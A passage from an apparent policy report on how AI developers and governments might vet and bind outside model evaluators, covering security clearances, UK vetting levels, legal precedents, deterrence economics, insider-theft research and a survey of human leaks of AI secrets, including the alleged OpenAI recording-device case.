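According to USFCR, the government's targets are 40 days for a Secret clearance and 75 for Top Secret, so both averages are more than three times the target.

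Official figures are lower than the industry averages. The Performance Accountability Council puts the average investigation at 60 days for cases that include Top Secret clearances, but that excludes the slowest tenth of cases. Its end-to-end figures also mix contractors with a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out. The industry averages are therefore the better guide for an AI evaluator.

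An evaluator who had applied for a Top Secret clearance on November 16, 2026, when OpenAI announced its embedded assessments, would have waited, on average, until mid-July 2027. Apollo Research's assessment is supposed to take four months and Transluce's six weeks.

Some people wait much less. The council estimates that about 80% of the people the government vets can start work after a preliminary check, although only about half of agencies supplied data and many of these jobs involve nothing classified. People who already have a clearance can move between posts in the Defense Department (now officially the Department of War) in about two days. Waits could fall further, as an official at the agency that runs most of the investigations said it was using AI for small decisions that it then passes to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance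 agency says*). But delays still affect the government's own technical hiring. In September, about 250 prospective employees of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

### British levels

The UK uses four main levels, and the rules depend more on how long someone has lived in the country than on their passport.

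| Level | What it is for | Usual UK residence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | checks on identity, right to work, recent jobs and unspent convictions; the minimum for government work | no fixed period |
| Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) | posts close to public figures, or with access to sites or information useful to terrorists | 3 years |
| Security Check (SC) | regular access to SECRET material | 5 years |
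| Developed Vetting (DV) | regular access to TOP SECRET material | 10 years |

In the United Kingdom, as in the United States, an employer has to sponsor anyone who seeks a clearance. Some posts are reserved for British nationals, but a foreign researcher who has lived in London for five years can often get Security Check (SC) clearance.

In its job advertisements, the UK's AI Security Institute typically requires the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) and strongly prefers people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), with higher levels for some roles. So the institute doesn't require every researcher to have a clearance for secret material, though it probably sees more unreleased models than anyone else outside the AI companies. It can also hire foreign nationals, which an American agency that required full clearances could not do.

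### Snepp and the profits of a book

The government's contracts with cleared people can be stricter than almost anything a developer could enforce. When Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968, he promised to publish nothing about the agency without its approval. He served in Vietnam, and in 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a critical account of the American withdrawal from Saigon, without submitting it for review. The government sued him, though it conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information.

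In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled against Snepp by six votes to three, without hearing oral argument. The majority held that his position of trust gave him a duty to submit his manuscript for review, whatever was in it. The court also imposed a constructive trust, which required him to hand all his profits from the book to the government. The majority preferred this to damages because the government couldn't easily prove its loss, and a trial over punitive damages might have forced it to reveal more secrets.

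This remedy looks attractive for a developer, which would have similar trouble proving its losses from a leaked training method. But Snepp was a government employee in a position of special trust, and the majority relied heavily on the needs of an intelligence service. Judges can also order a private person to give up profits from a breach of trust, but a visiting evaluator who deals with a developer at arm's length usually owes it only what the contract says.

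The remedy also works only where there are profits, as when an evaluator sells a training method or writes a bestseller. An evaluator who posted a safety finding online for free would have no profits to forfeit, and that kind of disclosure is the most likely to come from conscience. The remedy is also weaker against someone abroad. When a federal court awarded the government more than $5 million from Edward Snowden's memoir and speeches in 2020, he was living in Russia.

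### The argument for clearing evaluators

The case for using clearances at AI companies has four premises:

1. Clearances make people less likely to leak.
2. Some of a developer's secrets are as dangerous as those the government classifies.
3. The clearance system can lawfully cover these secrets and the people who see them.
4. The costs are bearable.

If all four are true, outside researchers who see the most dangerous material should need clearances, and so should employees who see it.

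The first premise is plausible. Government investigators can consult intelligence records that private screening firms cannot, and continuous vetting may catch problems that begin after hiring. It is harder to establish how much difference this makes, because people with clearances were responsible for some of the worst leaks in American history. Another difficulty for AI companies is that the 13 guidelines deal with loyalty to the country, so, like a conventional background check, they would miss an evaluator who advises an American rival.

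Under the "outside activities" guideline for security clearances, adjudicators may treat work for an organisation that analyses or publishes on "protected technology" as a possible concern, even if the organisation is American. If the government came to regard frontier AI as protected technology, the guideline would cover METR's ordinary work and could count against evaluators who seek clearance.

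The second premise holds for only some secrets. American rules define Top Secret information as information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security. The weights of a model that can carry out advanced cyberattacks might well meet that standard if a hostile government obtained them. It is much harder to argue that a training method leaked from Anthropic to OpenAI would meet it, since the leak would hurt Anthropic a great deal but the United States very little. Developers mostly fear that outsiders will leak secrets to competitors, which clearances aren't designed to prevent.

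### What the government can classify

The third premise is the weakest. A company can't grant a clearance, and the government normally can't classify a company's private information. Executive Order 13526, the main American rule on classification, covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. A model that Anthropic trains with its own money for its own customers doesn't qualify. The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, so an agency couldn't properly classify METR's finding about a gap in Anthropic's monitoring to spare the company bad publicity.

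Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. A model's answers could fall under that rule, so people who test models for nuclear knowledge may need clearances regardless of what the developer wants. A developer's classified contracts with the military also bring some of its work into the clearance system.

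The government has also started to classify the standards it applies to AI. RUSI criticised the June 2026 executive order on frontier models because a classified threshold determines which models the government may ask to preview. Outside evaluators without a clearance can't check whether the government is applying that threshold sensibly. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration still hadn't published its framework for reviewing models, and that it was unclear who had access to it. Clearing a few outside evaluators would help, because otherwise only the companies and the government could see the rules.

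Congress could at least give the third premise a legal basis by changing the law to let officials classify privately developed weights. Until then, if a developer required clearances for its unclassified systems, most evaluators would have no lawful way to obtain them. If it accepted only citizens instead, it would risk breaking discrimination law.

### Citizenship

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. It also cites MacroPolo, a think tank's research project, which found that 38% of the researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Neither figure measures citizenship, since some of these researchers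 have become Americans and some Americans study abroad. A citizens-only rule would almost certainly exclude a large share of AI companies' staff, but the companies don't publish figures, so nobody outside them knows how large.

Evaluation groups would probably suffer more than developers. A company with thousands of employees can move a foreign researcher to other work, but an evaluation group may have only one person who understands a particular kind of test. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) lists clearance delays and the citizenship requirement among the main barriers to the government bringing in outside AI experts during an emergency.

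Defenders of clearances can answer that the national security risk is real and that China in particular recruits AI researchers aggressively. NewKerala (2026) reported that a House investigation counted about 2,000 Chinese citizens working in the US national laboratories by 2025, and that senators who want to bar them all argue that nothing less would be reliable. But even a complete ban would miss American citizens whom a foreign government can pressure.

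### How defence research stays open

Not everyone who takes part in defence research needs a clearance. Ronald Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985 and still in force, keeps the results of fundamental research, meaning basic and applied science whose results are ordinarily published, as free of restrictions as possible. If national security requires secrecy, the directive makes classification the way to impose it. This discourages agencies from restricting unclassified work.

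Universities have generally kept classified research out of the departments where their students work. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, does its classified research at Lincoln Laboratory, about 15 miles from its main campus. A professor on campus can spend a career on military-funded mathematics without a clearance, but colleagues at the laboratory need one to do their work.

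The directive gives AI evaluators limited help because it excludes proprietary research, such as a developer's training methods. But evaluators also do their own research, and a new way to detect scheming is fundamental research if its inventors are free to publish it. A clearance requirement that covered everything an evaluation group did could prevent such work from being published openly, and open research on AI safety is one of the main things these groups produce.

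The physical separation is worth copying. A developer could keep weapons-related tests in a separate area with cleared staff and let uncleared evaluators study its monitoring elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues point out that even the most secure American government facilities admit uncleared visitors, who hand over their electronic devices and stay under constant escort.

### Who may criticise

The greatest drawback of clearances is that they would make evaluators less independent. A developer can already keep out an evaluator it dislikes. With clearances, the government could too, and for different reasons.

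Governments have used this power against critics. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled that decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The same order suspended the clearances of people at Krebs's employer, the security company SentinelOne. Given that precedent, a cleared evaluation group would have to consider that if one member publicly criticised the government, the whole team might lose the access its work depends on.

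Courts offer limited protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that judges should normally leave the decision to the executive. Judges can still hear some constitutional claims. In May 2025, a federal judge struck down an order against the law firm Perkins Coie that had suspended its lawyers' clearances. But litigation takes months, so an embedded assessment would be over before the court ruled.

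Clearances would let the government decide who can evaluate AI, and the government has its own interests in the results. It buys AI from the developers, has fought Anthropic in court and wants American developers to stay ahead of China's. An evaluator who found that a military AI product was unsafe would need the approval of the product's main customer to keep working. Supporters of clearances can fairly argue that developers already choose their own critics, and that an official with published guidelines and an appeals process offers a fairer procedure than a company with neither.

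### Proposals to vet AI companies' staff

Most recent proposals stop short of full clearances. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one kind of help the partnerships might include. It also ordered work on a reserve of AI experts outside government who could assist with national security problems. Reserve members would be natural candidates for early clearance, though the memorandum doesn't guarantee it.

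Just Security sets out the most detailed way to use that help. The article's authors want vetting to become stricter as access becomes more dangerous:

- Most staff would go through checks of their immigration status and of sanctions lists.
- People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would also answer questions about travel, money and contacts in certain countries.
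- The few who can move raw weights or switch off safeguards would face something close to a clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from the 13 guidelines and continuous vetting.

They borrow the second level from American arms-export rules, which let some organisations judge foreign employees by their "substantive contacts" with certain countries instead of by nationality alone. The levels are meant for employees but would also fit outside researchers well. A METR evaluator who reads incident reports would need little vetting, and one who tests whether an unreleased model can help with bioweapons would need more. Some researchers would still need an export licence for controlled material, and the government's policy is to refuse licences for sharing arms-related data with Chinese nationals.

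California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires employers who buy certain background reports to tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies can't run proper counterintelligence checks if they have to show the results to the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few sensitive roles. That could leave candidates worse off than applicants for a security clearance, who can usually learn the reasons for a refusal and contest them. A researcher shut out of every AI company by an unexplained recommendation would have no obvious way to correct a mistake. Any such scheme should let people appeal to someone independent who can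 read the file.

Other proposals largely leave open how to vet individuals. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. A Senate bill from Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign theft and sabotage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Another plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would station teams of federal examiners inside the companies with full access to facilities and models. Because the examiners would be government employees, vetting them would be much simpler than vetting a nonprofit's staff, but the plan would not help independent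 researchers gain access.

### Outsiders who need no clearance

Several older institutions let outsiders see extremely sensitive material without a clearance. They differ most in who can refuse the person.

| Arrangement | Who approves the person | What they sign | What they may take out | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiner | a federal banking agency; the bank has no veto | the oath and ethics rules of a public employee, nothing with the bank | whatever the agency needs, which it must keep confidential | dismissal; up to a year in prison for disclosing trade secrets |
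| International nuclear inspector | the International Atomic Energy Agency proposes; the state can refuse | a secrecy undertaking to the agency | what the agency needs to verify compliance; the state can keep sensitive designs on site | dismissal; prosecution only if the agency waives immunity |
| Court expert reading source code | one side chooses; the other can object and a judge decides | a promise to obey the court's protective order | notes and limited printouts, no electronic copies | contempt of court and financial penalties |
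| Researcher in a US federal statistical data centre | the Census Bureau, which also approves the project | a lifelong sworn oath | only results that officials have checked | up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine |

Banks can't refuse an examiner for being too strict, because the examiner's agency has legal power over them. The agency also owns the confidential reports its staff write. Charnock and colleagues report that outside specialists who join the European Central Bank's inspection teams in the euro area sign personal confidentiality agreements, and that the teams get read-only access to a bank's systems.

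Penalties for a leak can fall on the recipient's employer as well as on the individuals involved. In 2014, Rohit Bansal, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who had joined Goldman Sachs, obtained confidential documents from Jason Gross, a former colleague at the Fed. Both pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve, sums few individuals could pay. The equivalent for AI would be a heavy penalty for any developer that accepted secrets from a rival's evaluator, since the developer could afford to pay it.

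States can veto individual nuclear inspectors. A state has 30 days to accept or refuse an inspector proposed by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it can also object later. The IAEA's governing board can step in if repeated refusals obstruct inspections. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several inspectors, who made up about a third of the agency's most experienced group for the country. Iran had acted within its formal rights, and the agency could only protest. An AI developer with an unlimited right to refuse named evaluators could similarly exclude the METR staff who know its systems best, while still claiming to welcome outside scrutiny.

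Courts handle objections to outside experts better. In patent cases, the federal court for Northern California uses a model order that requires a party to name its expert and disclose the expert's recent clients before the expert sees the other side's secrets. The other side can object but must give reasons, and a judge decides if the two can't agree. The order also bars current and past employees of either party's competitors from acting as experts. The expert then reads the other side's code on a secured computer without internet access, and each visit is logged.

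OpenAI has already accepted an arrangement like this. In September 2024 it agreed to let representatives of authors who were suing it examine its training data in a secured room in San Francisco, on a computer without internet access. The representatives had no security clearances. The penalties for breaking a protective order can be substantial. In 2014 a judge ordered Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to pay more than $2 million after Samsung staff received confidential terms of Apple's licences that the firm had failed to redact.

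The statistical data centres are probably the closest model for embedded evaluation, because their users are outside researchers who want to publish. A researcher passes a government background check, takes the oath and works in a secure room, often at a university. Foreigners are eligible but normally must have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. Before any table leaves the room, officials check it for information that could identify a person or a business, not for conclusions the government would dislike. Britain accredits researchers for similar facilities and can withdraw accreditation from anyone who breaks the rules.

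Checking what evaluators take out of the room doesn't stop them from remembering training methods, so an evaluator who needs to know those methods would still have to accept temporary limits on working for rivals. But few evaluators would need to know them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that developers show some information to only part of an audit team, on site and under a stricter NDA. This would limit the most valuable secrets to one or two members of the team.

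AI companies and evaluators could set up most of this without a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation programme with different levels for different work, and an official "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. That body could also vet each person once for all developers. A developer could object to a named person within a week or two, but only for a stated reason, such as paid work for a rival. An independent expert would then rule on the objection. Only Congress could add criminal penalties like those for misusing census data, and it should limit them to leaks of information such as model weights and training methods. If the penalties also covered unwelcome findings, evaluators would have even more reason to keep quiet about a danger than they do under an ordinary NDA.

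## Whether these measures deter leaks

Criminal penalties, lawsuits and most clauses in an NDA rely on deterrence: a person who could leak decides not to, because they expect to be caught and punished. Developers also have three other ways to prevent a leak or limit its damage:

- Screening rejects a risky person before they get access. Background checks and clearances do this.
- Blocking makes the act difficult for anyone who tries it. Keeping weights on the developer's servers is an example.
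- Detection finds a leak, or preparations for one, early enough to cancel an account or get a court order.

Some measures work in more than one way. Logs help detect leaks even if nobody knows about them, but they deter only people who know about them and expect someone to read them. Google's logs helped convict Linwei Ding, but they evidently hadn't deterred the copying. An NDA works mostly by deterrence, but it also prevents some mistakes, because honest people learn from it what they have to keep secret.

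### When a threat is enough

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people commit crimes when the expected benefit outweighs the expected cost. In its simplest form, a threat deters a rational person if

p × S > G

where p is the chance of punishment, S is what the punishment would cost them and G is what they would gain from leaking. S includes their job, unvested shares, reputation and future earnings as well as any damages, fine or prison term.

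The following illustrative numbers assume that a leak would earn the person $0.3 million:

| Person | p | S | p × S | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 0.3 | $5 million | $1.5 million | yes |
| Remote outsider | 0.3 | $0.5 million | $0.15 million | no |
| Same outsider, on logged company devices | 0.9 | $0.5 million | $0.45 million | yes |

The first two rows support withholding access from outsiders, because an employee has ten times as much to lose. But a developer can deter an outsider without matching the employee's stake. Although it has little control over the outsider's stake, S, because it doesn't set their pay or promotion, it can raise the chance of punishment, p, by making them work on machines it monitors. With these numbers, the threat deters the employee if p is above 6%, and the outsider if p is above 60%.

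These results depend on the size of the gain. If a rival offered $0.5 million, the threat would no longer deter the outsider, even on logged devices. They also depend on what the person wants to leak. A 90% chance of punishment is believable for copying files, but logs can't record what a visitor remembers and later tells a competitor. If the chance of punishment for passing on a remembered training method is only 5%, the expected cost is $0.25 million for the employee and $0.025 million for the outsider, which is too little to deter either of them.

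The chance that a leaker is punished is the product of several chances. If a developer has an 80% chance of noticing a leak, a 70% chance of tracing it, a 60% chance of proving it and a 90% chance of getting the person punished, the overall chance is about 30%. Limiting who sees a document makes tracing easier. In 2017 the FBI identified Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor, as the source of a leaked intelligence report partly because an audit showed that only six people had printed it. Embedded teams are often about that size, so a leak of something that only the evaluators had seen would leave few suspects. If hundreds of employees had seen it too, tracing the leak would be much harder.

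### People outside the model

People who leak by accident don't weigh the gain from leaking against the penalty. Penalties can still make them more careful with their laptops, but can also discourage them from admitting a mistake. If a developer punishes an evaluator for promptly reporting a lost laptop, the next evaluator who loses one has a reason to keep quiet, which could delay the developer by hours in cancelling the credentials. Encryption and automatic account expiry are better protection because they don't depend on anyone paying attention.

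Someone who leaks for reasons of conscience chooses to do so, but not for money, and may accept the punishment in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo leaked nothing, but he risked most of his family's wealth by refusing OpenAI's exit terms. People willing to make that kind of sacrifice are hard to deter with a damages clause. Reducing what they gain by leaking would probably work better. If an evaluator can lawfully report a finding to someone who will act on it, going to a journalist adds less.

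Even a severe penalty may not deter a foreign agent who can leave the country, because the chance of punishment is low. If escape cuts the employee's chance of punishment from 30% to 5%, the expected cost is again $0.25 million, less than the $0.3 million gain. A government might also pay far more than that, or threaten the person's relatives, and no penalty from an American court can outweigh such a threat. Developers need to rely on blocking leaks by foreign agents, for example by making it impossible for any one person to copy the weights.

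Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be punished, and some people misjudge that risk. Confident thieves may hardly think about it.

### Certainty and severity

In the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has exactly the same effect as doubling the punishment. Research on ordinary crime suggests that the chance of being caught matters more. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews the evidence and singles out five studies of threatened imprisonment as convincing:

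| Threat | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jail, even briefly, for not paying court fines | randomised trial | strong incentive to pay |
| 25 years or more for a third serious felony in California | people with two qualifying convictions, and people tried for a second but convicted of something lesser | arrests about 20% lower in the first group |
| Much longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | adults and juveniles in Richmond; Richmond and similar cities | no apparent effect |
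| Adult courts from age 18 in Florida | offending just before and after the 18th birthday | a tiny drop, not statistically significant |
| Adult courts from the age of majority, across the US | young men's expectations and the crimes they reported | expected chance of jail for car theft up 5.2 percentage points; no convincing change in behaviour |

Nagin concludes that making an already long sentence longer deters few people, if any. The threat of jail for unpaid fines worked well because the punishment was imminent and almost certain, though it was also mild. Durlauf and Nagin similarly find overwhelming evidence that deterrence works in many settings but little evidence that harsher punishment adds much.

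The evidence on policing is stronger. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols at high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly by being present, and much less by solving crimes afterwards. The closest equivalents in a developer's office are an escort, a second person who must approve each download, and monitoring that visitors know about. A promise to investigate thoroughly after a leak is probably a weaker deterrent.

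Nagin also points out that an arrest can cost someone their job and reputation before any court has sentenced them. This should matter a great deal to evaluators, because they work in a small field where a credible accusation could stop every developer from letting them in. S may therefore be larger for an evaluator than their salary suggests. Honest evaluators also have this fear, and might avoid asking engineers legitimate questions in case someone later calls it snooping.

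Most of this research is about street crime and unpaid fines, which have little in common with selling a training method. An example from Nagin gives developers reason to be cautious about copying the police. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but the effect on fraud was smaller. Leaking is more like fraud, because the offender usually has permission to be in the building and often leaves no visible damage. Patrols deter robbers who can see them, so a developer has to make its monitoring just as obvious to someone working at a desk.

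### Thieves who signed and spies who passed

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme has collected cases of insider crime since 2002. One of its studies, *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011), examined 48 thefts of confidential information by current or former employees, contractors or business partners. In 44% of the cases, the thief disregarded an intellectual-property agreement that set out who owned the information. These agreements weren't necessarily NDAs, but they gave much the same warning.

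The thieves fell into two groups. In 27 cases someone acted mostly alone, usually to take information to a new job or their own business. Moore and colleagues call them "entitled independents" because many seemed to feel that their work belonged to them. They showed little concern about being caught, and fewer than a quarter explicitly deceived their employer. The other 21 cases involved a leader who recruited insiders or had some larger plan. Deception was about twice as common in this group, and 12 of the 21 cases were meant to benefit a foreign government or company.

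The sense of ownership could be a problem with evaluators too. An evaluator who finds that a safeguard fails may feel the finding is theirs, even if the contract makes it the developer's secret. Agreements that clearly leave evaluators the right to publish their conclusions might therefore reduce the temptation to leak. But the entitled thieves wanted to profit from their work, which is different from wanting the public to know about it.

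In 56% of the 48 cases, the thief stole something within a month of resigning, so monitoring was especially worthwhile during that period. It might be similarly worthwhile near the end of an embedded assessment. The developer knows the end date in advance, which is not usually true of a resignation, so it can schedule a review of the evaluator's downloads and revoke access that day.

The 44% figure can't show whether agreements work, because the study doesn't report how many honest workers had signed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thieves' colleagues signed agreements at one of three rates:

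| Colleagues who had signed | Thieves who had signed | Implied risk for a signer, compared with a non-signer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44% | about one-fifth |
| 44% | 44% | the same |
| 25% | 44% | more than twice |

An agreement seems highly protective in the first row and harmful in the last, though the figures for thieves are the same in both. Even the first row would not prove that agreements deter theft, because companies that require them may also hire more carefully. Moore and colleagues included only cases that reached a US court and had enough documents to study, and they warn against generalising from them. They found that thieves who had signed agreements were more likely to use deception, so an agreement may lead a determined thief to conceal the theft without preventing it.

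Studies of spies have the same limitation. The US Defense Department's Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC) keeps a database of Americans involved in espionage, which Katherine Herbig used in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) to study 173 people from 1947 to 2007. Most of them held clearances, though 37% of those who began spying after 1990 had no clearance that gave them access to classified information.

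The proportion of spies who held clearances doesn't show whether clearances work. Hardly anyone can steal classified information without one, so most spies would hold clearances even if the system stopped the great majority of would-be spies. A fair test would compare cleared people with similar people who had the same access but no clearance, but the government tries hard to prevent uncleared people from getting that access. The database shows that vetting and the threat of long imprisonment did not stop some people, but it covers only spies whom the authorities identified.

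Herbig's findings on motive are more useful for a developer. Two-thirds of the spies who began after 1990 volunteered, and about 80% received no payment, in some cases because investigators caught them before they were paid. Divided loyalties had become a more common motive. Someone who spies out of loyalty to another country isn't simply weighing financial gain against loss, so checks on debts and unexplained wealth would miss many of these people.

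### Threats that governments rarely carry out

Government employees who leak to the press can face severe penalties, but few have been prosecuted. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), David Pozen counted roughly a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in American history up to that time. Sharon LaFraniere reported in the New York Times the same year that agencies had referred 153 leaks to the Justice Department over four years, and that none had led to an indictment when officials counted them in 2009.

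These figures don't include people who were disciplined or lost a clearance, and a referral doesn't always identify a suspect. Prosecutions have also become more common. Winner, for instance, received more than five years in prison in 2018. But if even one leak in a hundred led to prosecution and a ten-year sentence, the average would be about five weeks in prison per leak. That is a weak deterrent for an official who expects to change a policy or end a rival's career.

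Pozen argues that the government tolerates leaks partly because it benefits from them. Senior officials use them to test ideas and explain policies without formally taking responsibility. If prosecutors punished every unauthorized leak, journalists and readers would assume that any unpunished leak was official. An AI company has a similar conflict of interest, because it may welcome a leak about an impressive unreleased model. If it strictly enforced its rules only against people who reveal safety problems, this would look like retaliation, and staff would learn that punishment depends more on the subject of a leak than on the rule.

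*Law and Innovation* (Png 2017) compared companies' research spending as US states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times. Stronger protection was associated with more spending by larger companies and in high-technology industries. This is consistent with managers thinking their secrets had become safer, but Png didn't count thefts. Companies might have spent more because they expected to win lawsuits, even if employees were just as likely to leak.

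Stronger protection can also have drawbacks. In *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay (2018) found that innovation fell when state courts sided with employers on the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which California rejects. The doctrine restricts honest people as well as thieves, so it may reduce leaks but also limit useful movement between companies.

### Why no study gives a clean estimate

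The number of known leaks is a misleading measure of deterrence because some leaks go undetected. Suppose 10 people leak from a company in one year and it catches 2 of them. It then tightens its monitoring, which deters some people, so only 6 leak the next year, but it catches 5. The number of people leaking has fallen by 40%, but the number caught has more than doubled, so a count of known cases would wrongly suggest that the new monitoring had made things worse.

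A researcher would also need a comparison group. Developers don't give NDAs to only half their evaluators, and it would be foolish to try this with training methods. A developer with strict contracts probably also has better logs, more valuable secrets and more careful staff. If it has fewer leaks, the cause could be the contract or any of these other differences. Moore and colleagues add that insider theft is so rare that studies which follow people forward in time will always be difficult.

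Researchers could run experiments on less dangerous behaviour that happens often enough to analyse. A developer could, for example, show some staff and visitors a weekly list of their own file transfers and compare how often they and everyone else sent work files to personal accounts. This would measure whether visible monitoring changes behaviour. It wouldn't reveal much about spies or people acting on conscience, who are unlikely to behave like someone who emails a spreadsheet home for convenience.

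### AI leaks and thefts by source

Publicly known cases are a poor sample of all leaks. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose little about incidents involving frontier models and that no comprehensive system for reporting them exists. Thefts that companies want to prosecute are also more likely to become public than thefts they fail to notice. The cases below are therefore examples and can't show who leaks most.

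| Source | Case | What got out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Linwei Ding, Google, from 2022 | files on chips and AI supercomputers | convicted of theft; appealing |
| Employee | Xuechen Li, xAI, 2025 | allegedly source code | denies wrongdoing |
| Employee | Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI, 2026 | allegedly recordings of meetings | pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Contractor | company doing data work for Anthropic, 2025 | guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning | open folder; no evidence of malicious use |
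| Approved researchers, or someone who got the files from them | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | model weights | uploader not publicly identified |
| Outside testers | artists with early access to OpenAI's Sora, 2024 | temporary public use of an unreleased video model | OpenAI suspended access |
| Customer | employee of a Mistral customer, 2024 | weights of an older model | Mistral confirmed the leak |
| Customer | DeepSeek, reported in 2025 | allegedly many OpenAI outputs, used to train its own models | OpenAI's allegation |
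| Intruder | hacker in NovelAI's systems, 2022 | source code and image-model weights | company confirmed the breach |
| Intruder | hacker in OpenAI's internal messaging, 2023 | details of AI designs that staff had discussed | reported in 2024 |

The Sora case is probably the best example of outside testers deliberately breaking a developer's rules. In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to the model put a tool online that let anyone use it. They objected to doing what they saw as unpaid publicity work for OpenAI and to needing the company's approval to share their videos. OpenAI suspended access within hours. The artists acted openly, so a better chance of catching them would have done little to deter them. OpenAI was protected mainly by keeping the model on its own servers, where it could switch it off.

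Nathan Labenz's case is closer to safety evaluation than the Sora artists' was, though much less clearly a leak. He tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022, before its release. By his own account, he was worried about how OpenAI was handling the model, discussed it with friends in AI safety and then approached a member of the company's board. OpenAI removed him from the testing programme. Talking to his friends may have broken his duty of confidentiality, but current agreements encourage evaluators to talk to the board. Like the Sora artists, he wanted to change how the company behaved and wasn't selling its secrets to a rival.

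Mistral's leak shows that a developer can trace a leak without much punishment following. The French company had hidden an identifying watermark in the model it gave an early customer. When a copy appeared online in January 2024, chief executive Arthur Mensch confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of that customer had leaked it. In public, Mensch merely suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral. This was sensible for an old model, but other customers could reasonably have concluded that the penalty for leaking one was small.

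According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI complained that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have abused OpenAI's ordinary interface by querying models automatically on a large scale. This would not require a disloyal insider, so background checks on visiting evaluators would not prevent it, but limits on queries and checks for suspicious accounts might.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The most recent major case concerns an employee, and its allegations have not been tested at trial. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The FBI arrested him on October 9, 2026, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026).

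The complaint alleges that on September 30 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Someone had installed it about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to enter it or join the meetings there. The Justice Department says those meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

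According to the complaint, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), Alfozan entered the room on October 5 and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff allegedly opened an unattended bag in another room and found a similar recorder, his wallet and his identity card. Investigators also allege that he used his wife's AI chatbot account to learn how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card.

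Prosecutors treated the OpenAI engineer as likely to flee. Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026) reports that a court filing showed tickets to Saudi Arabia via Istanbul for October 12, three days after his arrest. His wife and infant son left without him. Prosecutors allege that a Saudi military official bought the family's tickets, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors also said the engineer had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family.

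Magistrate Judge Alex Tse initially kept Alfozan in jail. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay his entire bond, an offer Tse compared to a blank cheque. On November 17, District Judge Vince Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's trial, set Alfozan's trial for January 20, 2027. Constantin's *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (2026) reports that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to the single charge, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors haven't charged him with espionage.

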